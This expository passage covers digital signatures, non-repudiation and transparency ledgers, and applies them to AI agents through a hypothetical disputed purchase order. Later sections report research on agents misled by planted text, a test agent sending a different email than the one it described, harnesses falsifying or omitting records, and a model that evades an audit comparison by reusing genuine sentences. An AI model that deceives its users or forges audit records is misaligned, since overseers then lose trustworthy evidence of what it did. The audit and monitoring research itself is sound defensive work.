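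Haber and Stornetta first considered a service that would keep a dated copy of every document. The service could read its clients' secrets, would need a lot of storage, and might lose or damage the copies. They solved those problems by having clients send only hashes, which the service would sign and return with the date. But the service could still conspire with a client to certify a false date.

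Haber and Stornetta linked the certificates to prevent backdating. Each certificate includes data from the request before it, and the service tells each client who came next. If Alder bribed the service to date a document a month early, other clients would already hold the certificates from that month, and none would contain the document's hash. A challenger could ask to see those clients' certificates. Haber and Stornetta saw one remaining way to cheat, which was to invent a chain of certificates so long that the challenger gave up before reaching the end.

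Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) used trees to reduce the work of storing and verifying certificates. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach considered logs whose only author is the operator, who may be dishonest. Much of the earlier work on authenticated data had assumed a trusted author. A dishonest author can sign a sound tree today and another tomorrow with an old entry changed. Crosby and Wallach therefore required the operator to prove on demand that an entry is present and that a newer version of the log agrees with an older one.

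These proofs are useful only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one honest auditor and require clients to send each signed root to auditors as soon as they receive it. Otherwise Alder could insert its order honestly, and a week later it and the operator could agree to go back to an earlier version of the log and continue from there without the order.

Certificate Transparency applied almost the same tree to website certificates. A certification authority may issue a certificate for a website to the wrong person without the site's owner ever finding out. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs, where owners can look for ones they never requested. Laurie and colleagues intend for browsers to eventually refuse certificates that are not in a log. The logs make a wrongly issued certificate hard to hide, though they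 do not prevent an authority from issuing one.

Alder could use a ledger of tokens in the same way. If suppliers shipped goods only for orders in the ledger, a thief with Alder's key would have to record each forged order there, where Alder could find it. Alder would also find it awkward to report in March that a thief had placed an order it could have seen in November.

In June 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force published *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (RFC 9943), which extends the design to many kinds of signed statements. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) wrote it mainly for software supply chains, where a statement might list a program's components or report a test. Unlike the drafts about AI agents, it has been through the organisation's approval process.

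Several of those drafts build on this architecture. *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) relies on it for non-repudiation, one of the draft's goals. In Emirdag's draft, the company running the agent signs the tokens, and a custodian with no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour runs the ledger. The readers are auditors, regulators, insurers and trading partners such as Birch. Toraman specifies how to package a token so that such a ledger can accept it.

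### Registering Alder's order

Under RFC 9943, Alder's order would enter the ledger in five steps.

1. **Login.** A client identifies itself to the ledger and submits the signed token. The client is normally Alder's harness but need not be. If the ledger gives Birch access, Birch can submit the token itself.
2. **Signature check.** The operator verifies Alder's signature and traces Alder's certificate to a root key that the ledger accepts.
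3. **Policy check.** The operator applies the ledger's own rules for admission. Emirdag's rules, for example, would exclude a token that did not continue the agent's hash chain.
4. **Entry.** The operator adds the token to the ledger.
5. **Receipt.** The operator returns a signed proof that the ledger contains the token. It may take its time over this, but it must not release a receipt before making the entry.

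The admission rules and the list of accepted root keys are entries in the ledger, so an operator can change them but cannot hide the change. The operator must also keep enough information for an auditor to repeat the checks on any token under the rules in force when the ledger admitted it. If Alder complains in March that the ledger should never have admitted the order, the auditor can see which rules applied in November.

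*CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, a companion document by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, defines the receipt, which contains the size of the tree, the token's position, the inclusion proof and the operator's signature on the root. The document recommends leaving out the root, so that Birch has to compute it from the token and the proof before checking the signature. If the receipt included the root, a badly written program might verify the signature without checking that the token and the proof produce that root.

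Birch can do this without connecting to the ledger or getting help from Alder. If *t*3 was the newest entry when Birch got its receipt, the tree had four entries and the proof contained only h2 and h01. The receipt remains valid as the ledger grows. To check that the eight-entry ledger still contains the order, Birch needs one more hash, h4567, which connects the old root to the new one.

RFC 9943 allows a reader to verify the receipt without checking Alder's signature, since the operator has already checked it. Birch should also check the signature, because the operator's software may accept one that Birch's stricter check would reject.

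Once the order is in the ledger, Alder can add to it but cannot withdraw it. A cancellation would be a new token, and readers would see both. RFC 9943 does allow entries to be removed if a thief obtains the ledger's own signing key. The operator can then return the ledger to its state before the theft and continue with a new key. If Birch's order were among the removed entries, Birch could register it again, because a token that already has a receipt is still a valid signed token, but the new entry would have a later date. Registering the order in two independent ledgers from the start would avoid this.

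If Alder does not want competitors to read its orders, it can sign and register a hash of the order, or choose a ledger that stores only hashes. A hash is enough to check that the order Birch produces is the one Alder registered, but not to recover the order if Birch loses it.

### Why the design needs both halves

Without a ledger, Alder could hide a signed token by leaving it out of the records it gives the auditor. It could also backdate one. Suppose that a week after the order, the price of the part falls to $90. Alder's staff sign a cancellation, date it 3 November at 14:20, and say that Birch ignored it. The signature is genuine even though the date is false. If both companies had agreed to use a ledger, the cancellation would appear in it a week after the order, and Alder would have to explain the delay.

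A token's place in the ledger shows that it existed by a certain point, but not how long before then Alder signed it. Birkholz and colleagues warn against assuming that tokens entered the ledger in the order they were signed, unless the ledger's policy promises this. Alder could claim that it signed the cancellation on time but was slow to register it. Birch can prevent that argument by agreeing with Alder in advance that a cancellation takes effect only when it enters the ledger.

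A ledger also does not force Alder to register anything. Birkholz and colleagues accept that a signer may submit only some of its statements, and advise readers to reject any statement without a receipt from a ledger the reader trusts. This advice works well for the order, because Alder wants the parts and Birch can refuse to ship them without a receipt, but it does not help with the stock report that Alder's agent read, because nobody outside Alder is waiting for that report's token.

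A ledger without signatures has the opposite weakness, because the operator can enter anything. Birch might pay the operator to enter "Alder ordered 400 units". The inclusion proof and every later consistency proof would be correct, because the tree preserves entries whether or not they are true. If the ledger accepts only tokens with Alder's signature, neither the operator nor Birch can invent an order. In RFC 9943's terms, nobody can "frame" a signer that has kept proper control of its keys.

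Birkholz and colleagues claim that the whole system provides three guarantees. The signature lets readers tell who made a statement, the ledger lets them audit the statement's history, and the two together let a signer efficiently prove that the ledger contains its statement. The last guarantee can help Alder as much as Birch. If Alder really did cancel at 14:20 and registered the cancellation promptly, its receipt is good evidence against a supplier that shipped the goods anyway.

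Toraman makes the narrower claim that registration adds another party's signed proof that the token is in a log, which Alder's self-signed chain cannot provide. But a receipt on Birch's disk does not show that the operator gives every reader the same log. To check that, somebody has to monitor the log and ask for consistency proofs.

### The argument in full

Suppose Birch has a token for 400 units that passes every check, and a receipt for it. The supporters' case that Alder made the token then depends on five premises.

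1. **The scheme binds the signer.** Only someone with the private key could have made this signature, and it fits no other token. If Alder says "We did not sign it", meaning that Birch forged the order or added a zero, this premise answers the denial.
2. **The key is Alder's.** A certification authority checked who Alder was before it signed the certificate. Alder therefore cannot say "We did not sign it" on the ground that the key belongs to another company.
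3. **Only Alder could use the key when the signature was made.** This answers "Someone stole our key."
4. **The signing time is fixed.** Alder signed the token no later than the moment it entered the ledger, while the key was still in use. This answers "Someone signed it later than it says."
5. **The ledger has one history.** The entry that Birch points to is the one the operator first stored, and Alder and the judge see the same entry. This answers "Someone changed the ledger."

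Therefore, Alder made the token.

The first three premises would be enough if Alder were certain to keep sole control of its key forever. But thieves copy keys and companies replace them, so the third premise can hold only for a limited period, and Birch has to show that the signature was made within it. Suppose Alder proves that a thief copied its key on 10 November. If the order entered the ledger on 3 November, that thief could not have signed it. Birch's evidence for the earlier date is the token's place in the ledger, so Birch also needs the fifth premise. Without it, the operator could have inserted a backdated entry and shown it only to Birch and the judge.

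The ledger helps much less if Alder says that the theft happened on 1 November. The order then falls within the period when the thief had the key, so its date can't show whether Alder or the thief signed it. Birch would have to ask why Alder, which could have seen the order in the ledger, did not report it at the time.

The argument also needs all five premises to hold. If each were 95% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five held would be about 77%. They are unlikely to be independent, because an intruder who took over Alder's harness could use the key, set the clock and decide which tokens to register, which would undermine the third and fourth premises together.

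Two of Alder's denials, that someone misled the agent and that the agent had no authority, are compatible with the whole argument. Alder can make either one while accepting that the agent placed the order and that Alder's key signed the record of it.

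## Why sceptics say a signature proves only that a key was used

A sceptic can accept the mathematics, the certificate and the ledger and still doubt that Alder made the token, because someone else might have used Alder's key. Carl Ellison and Bruce Schneier, two security specialists, set out this objection in Communications of the ACM in 2000. They wrote that Alice's signature on a message does not prove that Alice signed it, "only that her private key did". Cryptographic theory often ignores the computer that stands between Alice and her key.

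Schneier (2000) made the same point about his own teaching in *Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures*. For years he had explained that the signer of a message *m* computes *m*^*e* mod *n*, a formula from the RSA scheme. Yet he had signed thousands of documents without ever doing that calculation himself: "I am not signing anything; my computer is."

### Three ways to misuse a key

Suppose Alder employs a purchasing manager instead of an agent, and she approves each order on an office computer that holds Alder's key.

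Malicious software on that computer could use the key without her consent. It might sign an order for 400 units while she is at lunch, and she would not know until the parts arrived.

Even if Alder required her fingerprint for every signature, the software could wait until she approved an order for 40 units, then sign its own order for 400 while her screen still showed 40. Similarly, in the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the signing interface displayed one transaction while the signers signed another, according to *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026), a study of payments by AI agents.

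The software could also steal the key, letting the thief sign from anywhere. McCullagh and Caelli (2000), in *Non-repudiation in the digital environment*, describe a way to find keys on a disk. Keys look more random than most stored data, so a program can search for unusually random stretches. They also imagine a virus that sends the key to the virus's author, mails itself to five more people and then deletes itself. So finding Alder's computer clean in March would not show that it was clean in November.

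In all three cases, Birch ends up with a token that passes every check. The manager cannot protect herself by having her computer verify what it signed because, as Schneier points out, she has reason to distrust that same computer. Moving the key to a separate secure module makes it harder to steal, but the module still receives what it signs from the computer.

The argument shows only that other explanations are possible. An outsider with Alder's key would have little reason to send 400 parts to Alder's own warehouse, so an adjudicator might well decide that the manager had made a mistake. But the adjudicator would be relying on motive and circumstance, because the signature would show only that some person or program had used the key.

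### What lawyers and cryptographers mean by the word

In *Ten Risks of PKI* (public-key infrastructure, the system of certificates and certification authorities), Ellison and Schneier (1999) blame part of the problem on the term "non-repudiation". In academic cryptography, they write, it meant that nobody could break the signature algorithm, so no third party could forge a signature. Companies selling certificates gave the term a legal meaning and lobbied for laws making people responsible for whatever their keys signed. Ellison and Schneier name Utah and Washington as states with such laws. By contrast, they note, a customer can disown a credit-card charge for an order made by post or telephone, and the merchant then has to prove it.

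McCullagh, a lawyer, and Caelli, a computer scientist, examined the two meanings more closely. In law, an alleged signatory can always contest a signature as a forgery, or as genuine but obtained by fraud, undue influence or unconscionable conduct (taking unfair advantage of a much weaker party). The cryptographic definitions they found do not allow for these challenges. One describes an authentication that nobody can later refute. Another, which an Australian government expert group adopted in 1998, describes methods that prevent a person "from denying having performed a particular action". McCullagh and Caelli thought such wording was confusing lawmakers and would move the burden of proof onto the signatory or abolish the right to contest a signature.

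Shirey's 2007 glossary avoids the confusion by saying that a non-repudiation service cannot prevent repudiation. But the older idea was already in the standard certificate format, which includes a bit called nonRepudiation that marks a key as suitable for signatures its owner should not be able to deny. Later editions of the standard renamed the bit contentCommitment, but both names are still used. For example, a certificate library on docs.rs, a documentation site for the Rust programming language, keeps the old name and mentions the new one in a comment.

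The new name did not satisfy Ellison (2003), who complained on a cryptography mailing list that the draft definition still referred to a signer with an "intent to be bound". A key cannot be legally bound to anything, so the signer had to be a human or an organisation. The draft therefore assumed a link from what a key does to what a person does, which Ellison wanted to remove from the literature.

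### Who was present when the key signed

The traditional protection against someone falsely denying a paper signature is a witness, an independent adult who watches the person sign. McCullagh and Caelli argue that certificates provide nothing comparable. A certification authority vouches for a key, perhaps months before the order, and plays no part in the signing. Birch checks the certificate after the signature exists. A ledger's operator is in much the same position as the authority, since it first sees the token after Alder's key has signed it.

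McCullagh and Caelli also point out that a person with a pen controls the whole act of signing, while a person at a computer has to trust the machine to sign only the intended document. They propose a trusted signing system whose design and source code independent evaluators have examined. They compare it to the payment terminals in Australian shops, where a secure PIN pad sits beside an ordinary cash register that nobody needs to trust. Without such a system, they conclude, neither side can produce the evidence it needs. The manager cannot show that malicious software signed the order, and Birch cannot show that the manager signed it herself.

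Wayner (2000), replying to Schneier on a mailing list, thought these standards were much too strict and that ink would fail them too. Children forge their parents' signatures on school notes, managers sign with a scrawl that is easy to copy, and anyone can replace a page in a paper contract. The law still accepts even an X from someone who cannot write, if the person meant to be bound by it. Schneier had conceded some of this, noting that a court cannot accept a disputed ink signature on sight and needs testimony or a handwriting expert.

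Wayner is right that paper is weak evidence, and few purchase orders ever had a witness. But a forged handwritten signature usually differs a little from a real one, which gives an expert something to examine. A thief with Alder's key produces signatures that are mathematically as good as Alder's own, so the expert has to examine the computer instead and work out what was running on it months earlier.

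### Roe on evidence

Roe reached a similar position through a more general argument. An adjudicator has evidence rather than mathematical proof, and has to ask which accounts of events fit it. A non-repudiation protocol aims to leave only one. Roe argues that there are always others, because somebody may have tampered with a "tamper-proof" device, or a trusted third party may be lying or less independent than it claims. Much of the evidence in such a protocol is still testimony, even when mathematics accompanies it.

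An adjudicator who only asks which party is lying will get the wrong answer if both are honest. Suppose the manager typed 40, a faulty order form added a zero, and the computer signed an order for 400. Alder's staff say they ordered 40 units, Birch's staff say they received an order for 400, and both are telling the truth. Roe would like the evidence to support a reconstruction of events even when it contradicts both sides.

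The mechanism itself can also fail. An attacker may obtain a key despite every precaution. The usual remedy is revocation, a public notice that a key should no longer be trusted, but this allows an owner who regrets an order to falsely report a theft. Good physical security makes real thefts rare, but it cannot prevent false reports. Roe knew of no revocation mechanism that would remove every doubtful case.

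Roe observes that a non-repudiation service gives evidence only of its own use. Designers try to make the computer sign only when the event they want to prove happens, such as a manager approving an order. The signature is then strong evidence of the manager's approval, but only to the extent that the design works.

When nobody can establish the facts, Roe suggests two more modest aims. One is justification, showing that a party made every check it was supposed to, so that nobody can call it negligent. The other is obligation, having rules that determine who must put matters right even if the cause never becomes clear. If the rules made Alder liable for every order signed with its key before it reported the key stolen, an arbitrator could settle the dispute without finding out who had signed. This might be unfair to Alder, but it would be predictable, and Alder could insure against it.

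### Messages that should stay deniable

Roe also doubts that undeniable records are always desirable. A security service helps one party against another, so every such service is a threat from somebody's point of view. Evidence that helps Birch may harm Alder, and Alder may have a respectable reason for not wanting it to exist. Roe calls the opposite service plausible deniability and gives four reasons for wanting it:

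- In a vote, people are harder to coerce if nobody can find out afterwards how they voted.
- An employer may press job applicants to hand over their medical records. If only authorised people can check that a copy is authentic, the employer gains little by demanding one.
- A publisher may give paying customers a way to confirm that their copy is authentic. If they cannot pass that assurance on, a pirated copy is worth less.
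- A company may use signatures only for something minor, such as logging in. If a fault produces a signature on what looks like a valuable contract, the company could owe far more than it ever meant to risk.

The last reason applies to Alder, whose harness signs a token at every step. Signed enquiries also carry a commercial risk. If the agent signs a request for a quote, Birch can show it to Alder's competitors, who can verify for themselves that Alder is short of parts.

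A message authentication code avoids this because Birch can verify it but cannot use it to convince anyone else, which is also why these codes are useless to a judge.

A one-time pad, a cipher that uses each key only once, even lets two parties substitute a false message for the real one. The sender combines a message *M* with a secret random key *K* of the same length, using an operation written ⊕ that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. If *M* is 1010 and *K* is 0110, the sender transmits

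*C* = *M* ⊕ *K* = 1100.

The recipient computes *C* ⊕ *K* and gets 1010 back. Suppose the two later want to pretend that the message was *M*′ = 0011. They destroy *K* and store a replacement,

*K*′ = *M*′ ⊕ *C* = 1111.

An investigator who intercepted the ciphertext 1100 and then seizes the replacement key, 1111, will compute 1100 ⊕ 1111 = 0011, which is the false message. No amount of computing power can reveal the substitution. Roe calls it a paradox that anyone who admits to using such a service in order to deny a message has more or less admitted to lying.

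Alder cannot make the same message both provable and deniable to the same audience. It could sign its orders and protect its price enquiries with a shared key, but an auditor would then have weaker evidence of whether the agent had compared prices.

### What the sceptics accept

Ellison and Schneier do not reject digital signatures between businesses. In Communications of the ACM, they suggest that a company could use its signing computer only for signing, keep it off the network and let only approved people near it. Two companies could also sign a paper contract in which they list the keys they will use and agree to accept digital signatures.

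The sceptics had a precedent in cheque-writing machines, which businesses had used for at least 50 years. In the United States, a machine's signature was legally binding only if two parties had agreed by contract to accept it. The machines were easier to secure than a computer, since a company could lock one away between uses.

Under the contract, Alder's obligation now comes from a promise its directors signed in ink, so Birch has to show that the order was signed with a listed key, but not who was at the keyboard. Alder accepts the risk of malicious software on its own machines and can ask for better terms in return. Ellison and Schneier add that the companies don't need a certification authority for this, and that involving one might make them less secure.

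Schneier's remedy was a small handheld computer with its own screen and keyboard, on which the manager could read an order before signing it. Her signatures would be as trustworthy as the device, so their security would depend on it rather than on mathematics. Schneier also saw no problem when the sums were small, or when it was enough to know which computer had signed.

Aram Perez agreed with Ellison and Schneier that a valid signature does not show who authorised the use of the key, but complained that they had left readers with no idea what to do. In *Response To "Ten Risks Of PKI"*, Perez argued that people use security to reduce risk to an acceptable level, much as they accept some danger when they drive or fly. A smart card, for example, protects well against theft because it holds the only copy of a key and its owner carries it. It offers little protection against someone substituting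 a different document for the owner's, and Ellison and Schneier had already asked whether an infected computer could get a secure device to sign something its owner never intended.

### When nobody is present at the signature

Now suppose Alder replaces the manager with its agent. Some designers still make the claim the sceptics attacked. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving agents digital identities, says that any action signed with an agent's private key creates "an incorruptible proof". On the sceptics' argument, the signature proves only that the key was used to sign something.

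*InterSAGE* leaves Alder one possible denial, that its kernel was compromised, and proposes to test that claim against records of how Alder protected and deployed the kernel. This is a reasonable answer to theft, but an intact kernel will still sign if a planted instruction leads the agent to request a signature.

Schneier imagined Alice telling a court that her key had signed a document she never saw. If a purchasing manager said this about an order, it would be a striking claim and a reason to look for malicious software. Once an agent does the buying, Alder's staff can truthfully say it about every order, including the ones they are happy with, so the claim no longer helps an adjudicator tell a bad order from a good one. A valid signature also does not suggest that anybody at Alder knew about the order. It is better evidence about Alder as an organisation, which chose to deploy the agent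 and let it use the key.

An agent normally uses its key without a person's knowledge, which counted as an attack in 2000. An attacker may be able to misuse the key without infecting anything, by planting text that the agent reads. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) finds that key hardware cannot distinguish a request that reflects the operator's intent from one that an outsider has injected. Theft may also be easier. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) says that today's agents hold secrets that are broad in scope and easy to copy, behind controls that an agent "can be talked out of".

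Substitution becomes a risk again whenever a person has to approve what the agent does. In one test scenario in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an agent describes the email its user expects but sends a different one to an attacker. In another, the details change between approval and execution. Both resemble the Bybit theft, except that the person now acts through an agent.

It also becomes harder to say whose intention the signature reflects. Roe observed that a running program combines the intent of its programmers and its user, and that a non-repudiation service cannot separate the two. Alder's order reflects the work of the model's developer, the harness's programmers, the staff who wrote the agent's instructions, and perhaps a stranger who wrote something the agent read.

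Using an agent weakens the isolated device more than any other remedy the sceptics accepted. Alder can isolate the key, but not the agent, which must go online to collect quotes. Sambrook and Sovio can block substitution when a person fixes the document in advance, because their software compares its hash with that of whatever the agent submits. When the agent writes the document itself, they fall back on asking a person. Alder's agent had to write the order itself, because nobody knew the price or quantity before it started work. A manager who approved every order would restore the human presence Schneier wanted, but would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

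The paper contract works better for agents, because it never depended on anyone being present. Alder and Birch could list the agent's key in a contract and agree that Alder will honour any order signed with it for up to $10,000. Alder would then owe $5,200 for an order of 40 units, whatever its staff had seen or intended. An order for $52,000 would be over the limit, so Birch would know to telephone before shipping the parts. But two companies can only rely on such a contract if they already deal with each other, and an agent may order from a supplier it found a minute earlier.

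## Why some want the record written by someone other than the actor

A contract can settle who pays for a signed order, but an auditor who wants to know what else Alder's agent did that day has to rely on the tokens that Alder's harness wrote. A valid signature will not reveal whether the harness wrote a false token or failed to write one. Some researchers therefore care more about who wrote the record than about who held the key.

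Suppose the agent, while looking for a better price, emailed Birch's confidential quote to a rival supplier, and the harness wrote no token for the email. Alder's five tokens would still form an unbroken chain, because a chain links only the tokens that exist. Signatures and hash chains can hold Alder to what it recorded by showing that nobody has changed the record since Alder sealed it, but they don't show that the record was true or complete at the time.

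### Losing entries without breaking the chain

Even an honest company can lose entries. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a service that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a company's rules and adds every decision to a hash chain in a database. In five runs, Shaw let the database report entries as saved before they had reached the disk, then crashed it. The crashes erased the records of seven decisions that the client program had already received, at least one in every run. All the chains still passed verification because only their newest entries were missing.

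The service normally saves each decision before announcing it, and gives no decision if it cannot save one. With this rule in force, Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, and found no announced decision missing from the record. The rule limited one customer to about 58 decisions a second on Shaw's laptop. The faults also led the service to record 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived after the client's deadline. An entry allowing an order therefore does not prove that the agent placed it.

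Saving an entry first protects it against crashes, but not against a company that wants it to disappear. Shaw could detect the losses only because the test client kept its own list of the answers it had received.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence by the strongest adversary it can withstand. An agent's own account withstands none. Logs that the agent's provider controls are safe from the agent but not from the provider. Ledger entries withstand later tampering if outsiders have countersigned the ledger's state. Only records from protected hardware that attests to the software running on it can withstand someone who invents an entry.

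Even the highest grade does not show how much of an event the record covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification provider that kept digests of pages at 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the page. For 74 of those, its software had stopped at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A digest of half a page can still be correct, signed and countersigned. If Alder's harness cut off the stock report in the same way, the input hash in its token would cover only the part it kept. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what it left out.

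### A false record with a valid chain

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies whether outsiders can check the records that harnesses write. It calls a record "hearsay" if the only evidence for it comes from the program that wrote it.

Their audit of the source code of 16 agent frameworks found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three wrote their own permanent audit logs, and the other thirteen kept no such log. A language model read the code and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. A model from a second company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no record that an outsider could check independently. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

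Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a harness for coding agents, and made aider falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a paragraph in which the model appeared to report that every test had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, as it had to, because the harness computes the chain over whatever it writes.

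Records also go wrong when nobody interferes. SWE-agent, another widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor its own objection. Dai and colleagues ran the unmodified program 28 times with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found tool calls missing from the record in 19 runs. Of the 412 calls the model sent, 37 were missing:

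- 21 had arrived together with other calls.
- 14 contained a setting that SWE-agent does not accept.
- 2 had no known explanation.

SWE-agent did not carry out the calls it rejected, so most of these gaps hide the model's attempts rather than its actions. An auditor might still want to know that Alder's agent had first tried to order 4,000 units. The researchers found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would mislead a reader, and nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent.

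### What readers noticed

Dai and colleagues also tested whether three AI models and a panel of people could spot a false record by careful reading, without outside help. The records were useful to these readers. In 74% to 91% of runs with a record, the models correctly named the fault that the coding agent had to fix, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the finished code.

Readers were much worse at spotting alterations. The researchers copied 115 records and removed, changed or invented one entry in each copy. They refined the method until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, could not reliably pick the altered one, so the results apply to careful forgeries. Each reader then judged one version at a time. The table gives the human panel's verdict as the majority of three people.

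| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also called two in five clean records altered.

A missing entry left almost no sign for the models to notice. When the researchers asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude doubted 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 honest ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of the 14 honest ones. Both did better with the invented paragraph, which described a test run even though the record contained no output from one. Claude caught it every time, and DeepSeek caught it 11 times out of 14.

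The models also overrated their evidence. They classified 87% to 96% of their cited passages as resting on more than the agent's own words, but a mechanical check found that 41% to 69% did.

### Comparing two records

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose a second log, kept by an outside process that the harness cannot write to or bypass. The process monitors the harness's calls to the model and its actions on files and programs, because every harness has to do both.

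1. A relay between the harness and the model copies every request and every reply.
2. A monitor records each program that starts and each file that changes. It also records the program's exit code, a number that shows whether the program reported success.
3. The process links these entries in a hash chain, and a public service timestamps the newest one.
4. After the run, software compares the two records in both directions. If an entry appears only in the outside log, the harness left it out. If an entry appears only in the harness's record, the harness invented or changed it.

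In Alder's case, the relay would hold the model's reply asking for 400 units, so a harness record showing 40 would not match it.

For their strictest test, Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules before any of the records existed and confined each harness so that it could reach the outside only through the relay. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 clean records. It did report missing calls in 15 of the clean records, but SWE-agent had in fact left those calls out. One of the two alterations it missed changed a failed test to a passed one in the last output of a run, which the harness never sends back to the model.

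These results took preparation, because each harness has its own record format and harmless quirks. In an earlier test, too few exceptions had been written in advance, and the comparison flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Adding more exceptions reduced this to 1. All the runs were programming tasks of at most seven minutes, so an agent that trades for weeks may produce quirks that no rule covers yet.

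The researchers also gave an attacking model the rules and asked it to slip one invented entry into each of 100 records. Under the original rules, all 65 attempts that used newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record succeeded. The researchers made a one-line repair after the first 50 records, and it caught every attempt in the other 50.

A harness might also give the model the same false result that it writes in its record, for example by changing a failed test to a passed one before the model sees it. The copied traffic then contains the false result too. Dai and colleagues built such a harness. In all 11 runs where it had a failed test to hide, the test program's exit code revealed the change.

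The method assumes that whoever runs the outside log is honest. If Alder ran it, Alder could rewrite both records. But the model's provider may keep its own copies of the calls, which Alder cannot change. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls from their strictest test, and all matched the outside log exactly. When they later tested two more harnesses, the provider returned copies of only about three calls in four, so an auditor cannot count on a full set.

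### Why a signed log cannot show that nothing went wrong

Suppose Birch suspects that someone leaked its quote. Alder replies that its agent emailed no quotes to outsiders in November without a manager's approval, and offers its signed tokens as evidence. Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that such tokens cannot support this kind of claim.

Zhao allows three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. A rule for reaching them is sound if it never supports a false claim and never contradicts a true one. Now imagine two versions of November:

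- **Version 1:** The agent emailed two quotes. A manager had approved both, and the harness wrote a token for each.
- **Version 2:** The agent emailed the same two quotes, and also sent Birch's quote to a rival without approval. The harness wrote no token for the third email.

Alder hands over the same two tokens with the same valid signatures in both versions, so a rule that uses only those tokens must return the same verdict in both. The only sound verdict is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in version 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in version 1.

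More generally, if every possible history could contain one more violation without changing the independent records, no sound rule can ever return "supported". Storing the tokens in a ledger doesn't change this as long as Alder decides which ones to submit.

However, a single unapproved email can refute the claim. Suppose another team runs Alder's mail server, and its log shows that the agent sent the third email, while a separate log of managers' approvals is complete for the period and contains none for that email. Together, the two logs show that the agent sent an unapproved email, no matter how many other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor has to check every email the agent sent and needs some assurance that none are missing. The mail server's log would provide that assurance if the agent had no other way to send email.

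The approvals log has to be complete, because an approval missing from an incomplete log may still have been given. In one of Zhao's invented cases, a firm loses an hour of its approvals log while moving data to new storage. Zhao's verdict on an email from that hour is "undecidable", and reporting a violation would be an error. In another case, the agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail server shows four from the agent's account. This does not prove that the agent sent the fourth, since a person could have used the same account. Zhao recommends that the mail server also record which program sent each message.

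The proof assumes that independent records are accurate, and that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. Sceptics would question the second assumption, because a thief with Alder's key could sign a token for an email that the agent never sent. A finding against Alder is therefore safer if it is based on the mail server's log rather than on Alder's tokens alone.

### Records signed by the service

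In Basu's system, the harness instead of the model writes the record, but the harness still belongs to whoever runs the agent. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) goes further by having each service sign a record of what it receives from the agent.

Figuera's protocol, Sello, is for owners who do not fully trust the company that runs their agent. Suppose Alder rents its agent from a hosting company.

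1. The agent calls a service and presents an access credential. The credential contains Alder's public encryption key, and its issuer has signed it, so the agent cannot substitute a different key.
2. The service checks the credential, then carries out the request or refuses it.
3. It writes a record with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
4. It encrypts the record so that only Alder can read it, then signs the encrypted record with its own key.
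5. It sends the signed record to a public ledger, which returns an inclusion proof.

To find the records later, Alder hashes the credential and searches the ledger for entries with that hash. It checks each inclusion proof, looks up the service's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the record. Neither the agent nor the hosting company has a key that could forge a record. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, a service took about 0.45 milliseconds to make a record and the owner took about 0.28 milliseconds to check it.

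An email provider that used Sello would sign a record of the message sent to the rival supplier, regardless of what the harness recorded. The provider has no stake in the dispute between Alder and Birch, so its record would be good evidence.

Sello helps less with the disputed order, because Birch ran the service that the agent called. Birch's signed record of 400 units shows only what Birch claims, so Birch still needs a token with Alder's signature. If the token and Birch's record contain the same hash of the order message, neither company can later substitute a different message. Signet, which Figuera considers the closest existing system, already lets both sides sign.

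In May 2026, Figuera wrote that no services were using Sello and saw no reason for any to start, since the service does the work and the owner gets most of the benefit. That could change if a law required such records, if payment systems paid only the services that issued them, or if customers would pay more for them.

### Signatures from a key the author never holds

K-Veritas, Keita and Homan's system, leaves the recording on the author's own computer and moves only the signing key elsewhere. Its main users are researchers, who might be tempted to make their results look better.

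1. The researcher starts an experiment through K-Veritas by adding a short prefix to the usual command.
2. An observer program captures everything the experiment prints and hashes the source files before and after the run. Every second, it also measures how hard the computer is working.
3. At the end, the observer reduces the whole session to one digest and sends only that to a signing service.
4. The service signs the digest with a key that the researcher never holds.

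With K-Veritas, a researcher cannot change an accuracy of 91% to 94% in the report without a new signature from the service. The service also registers every run when it ends, including failed ones, and the report gives the total number of runs and the number the researcher kept. This makes it harder to repeat an experiment twenty times and report only the best result. K-Veritas was still small in October 2026, when its public registry held 43 records.

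The same holds for an agent's hash chain, which Alder could rebuild if it held the signing key itself.

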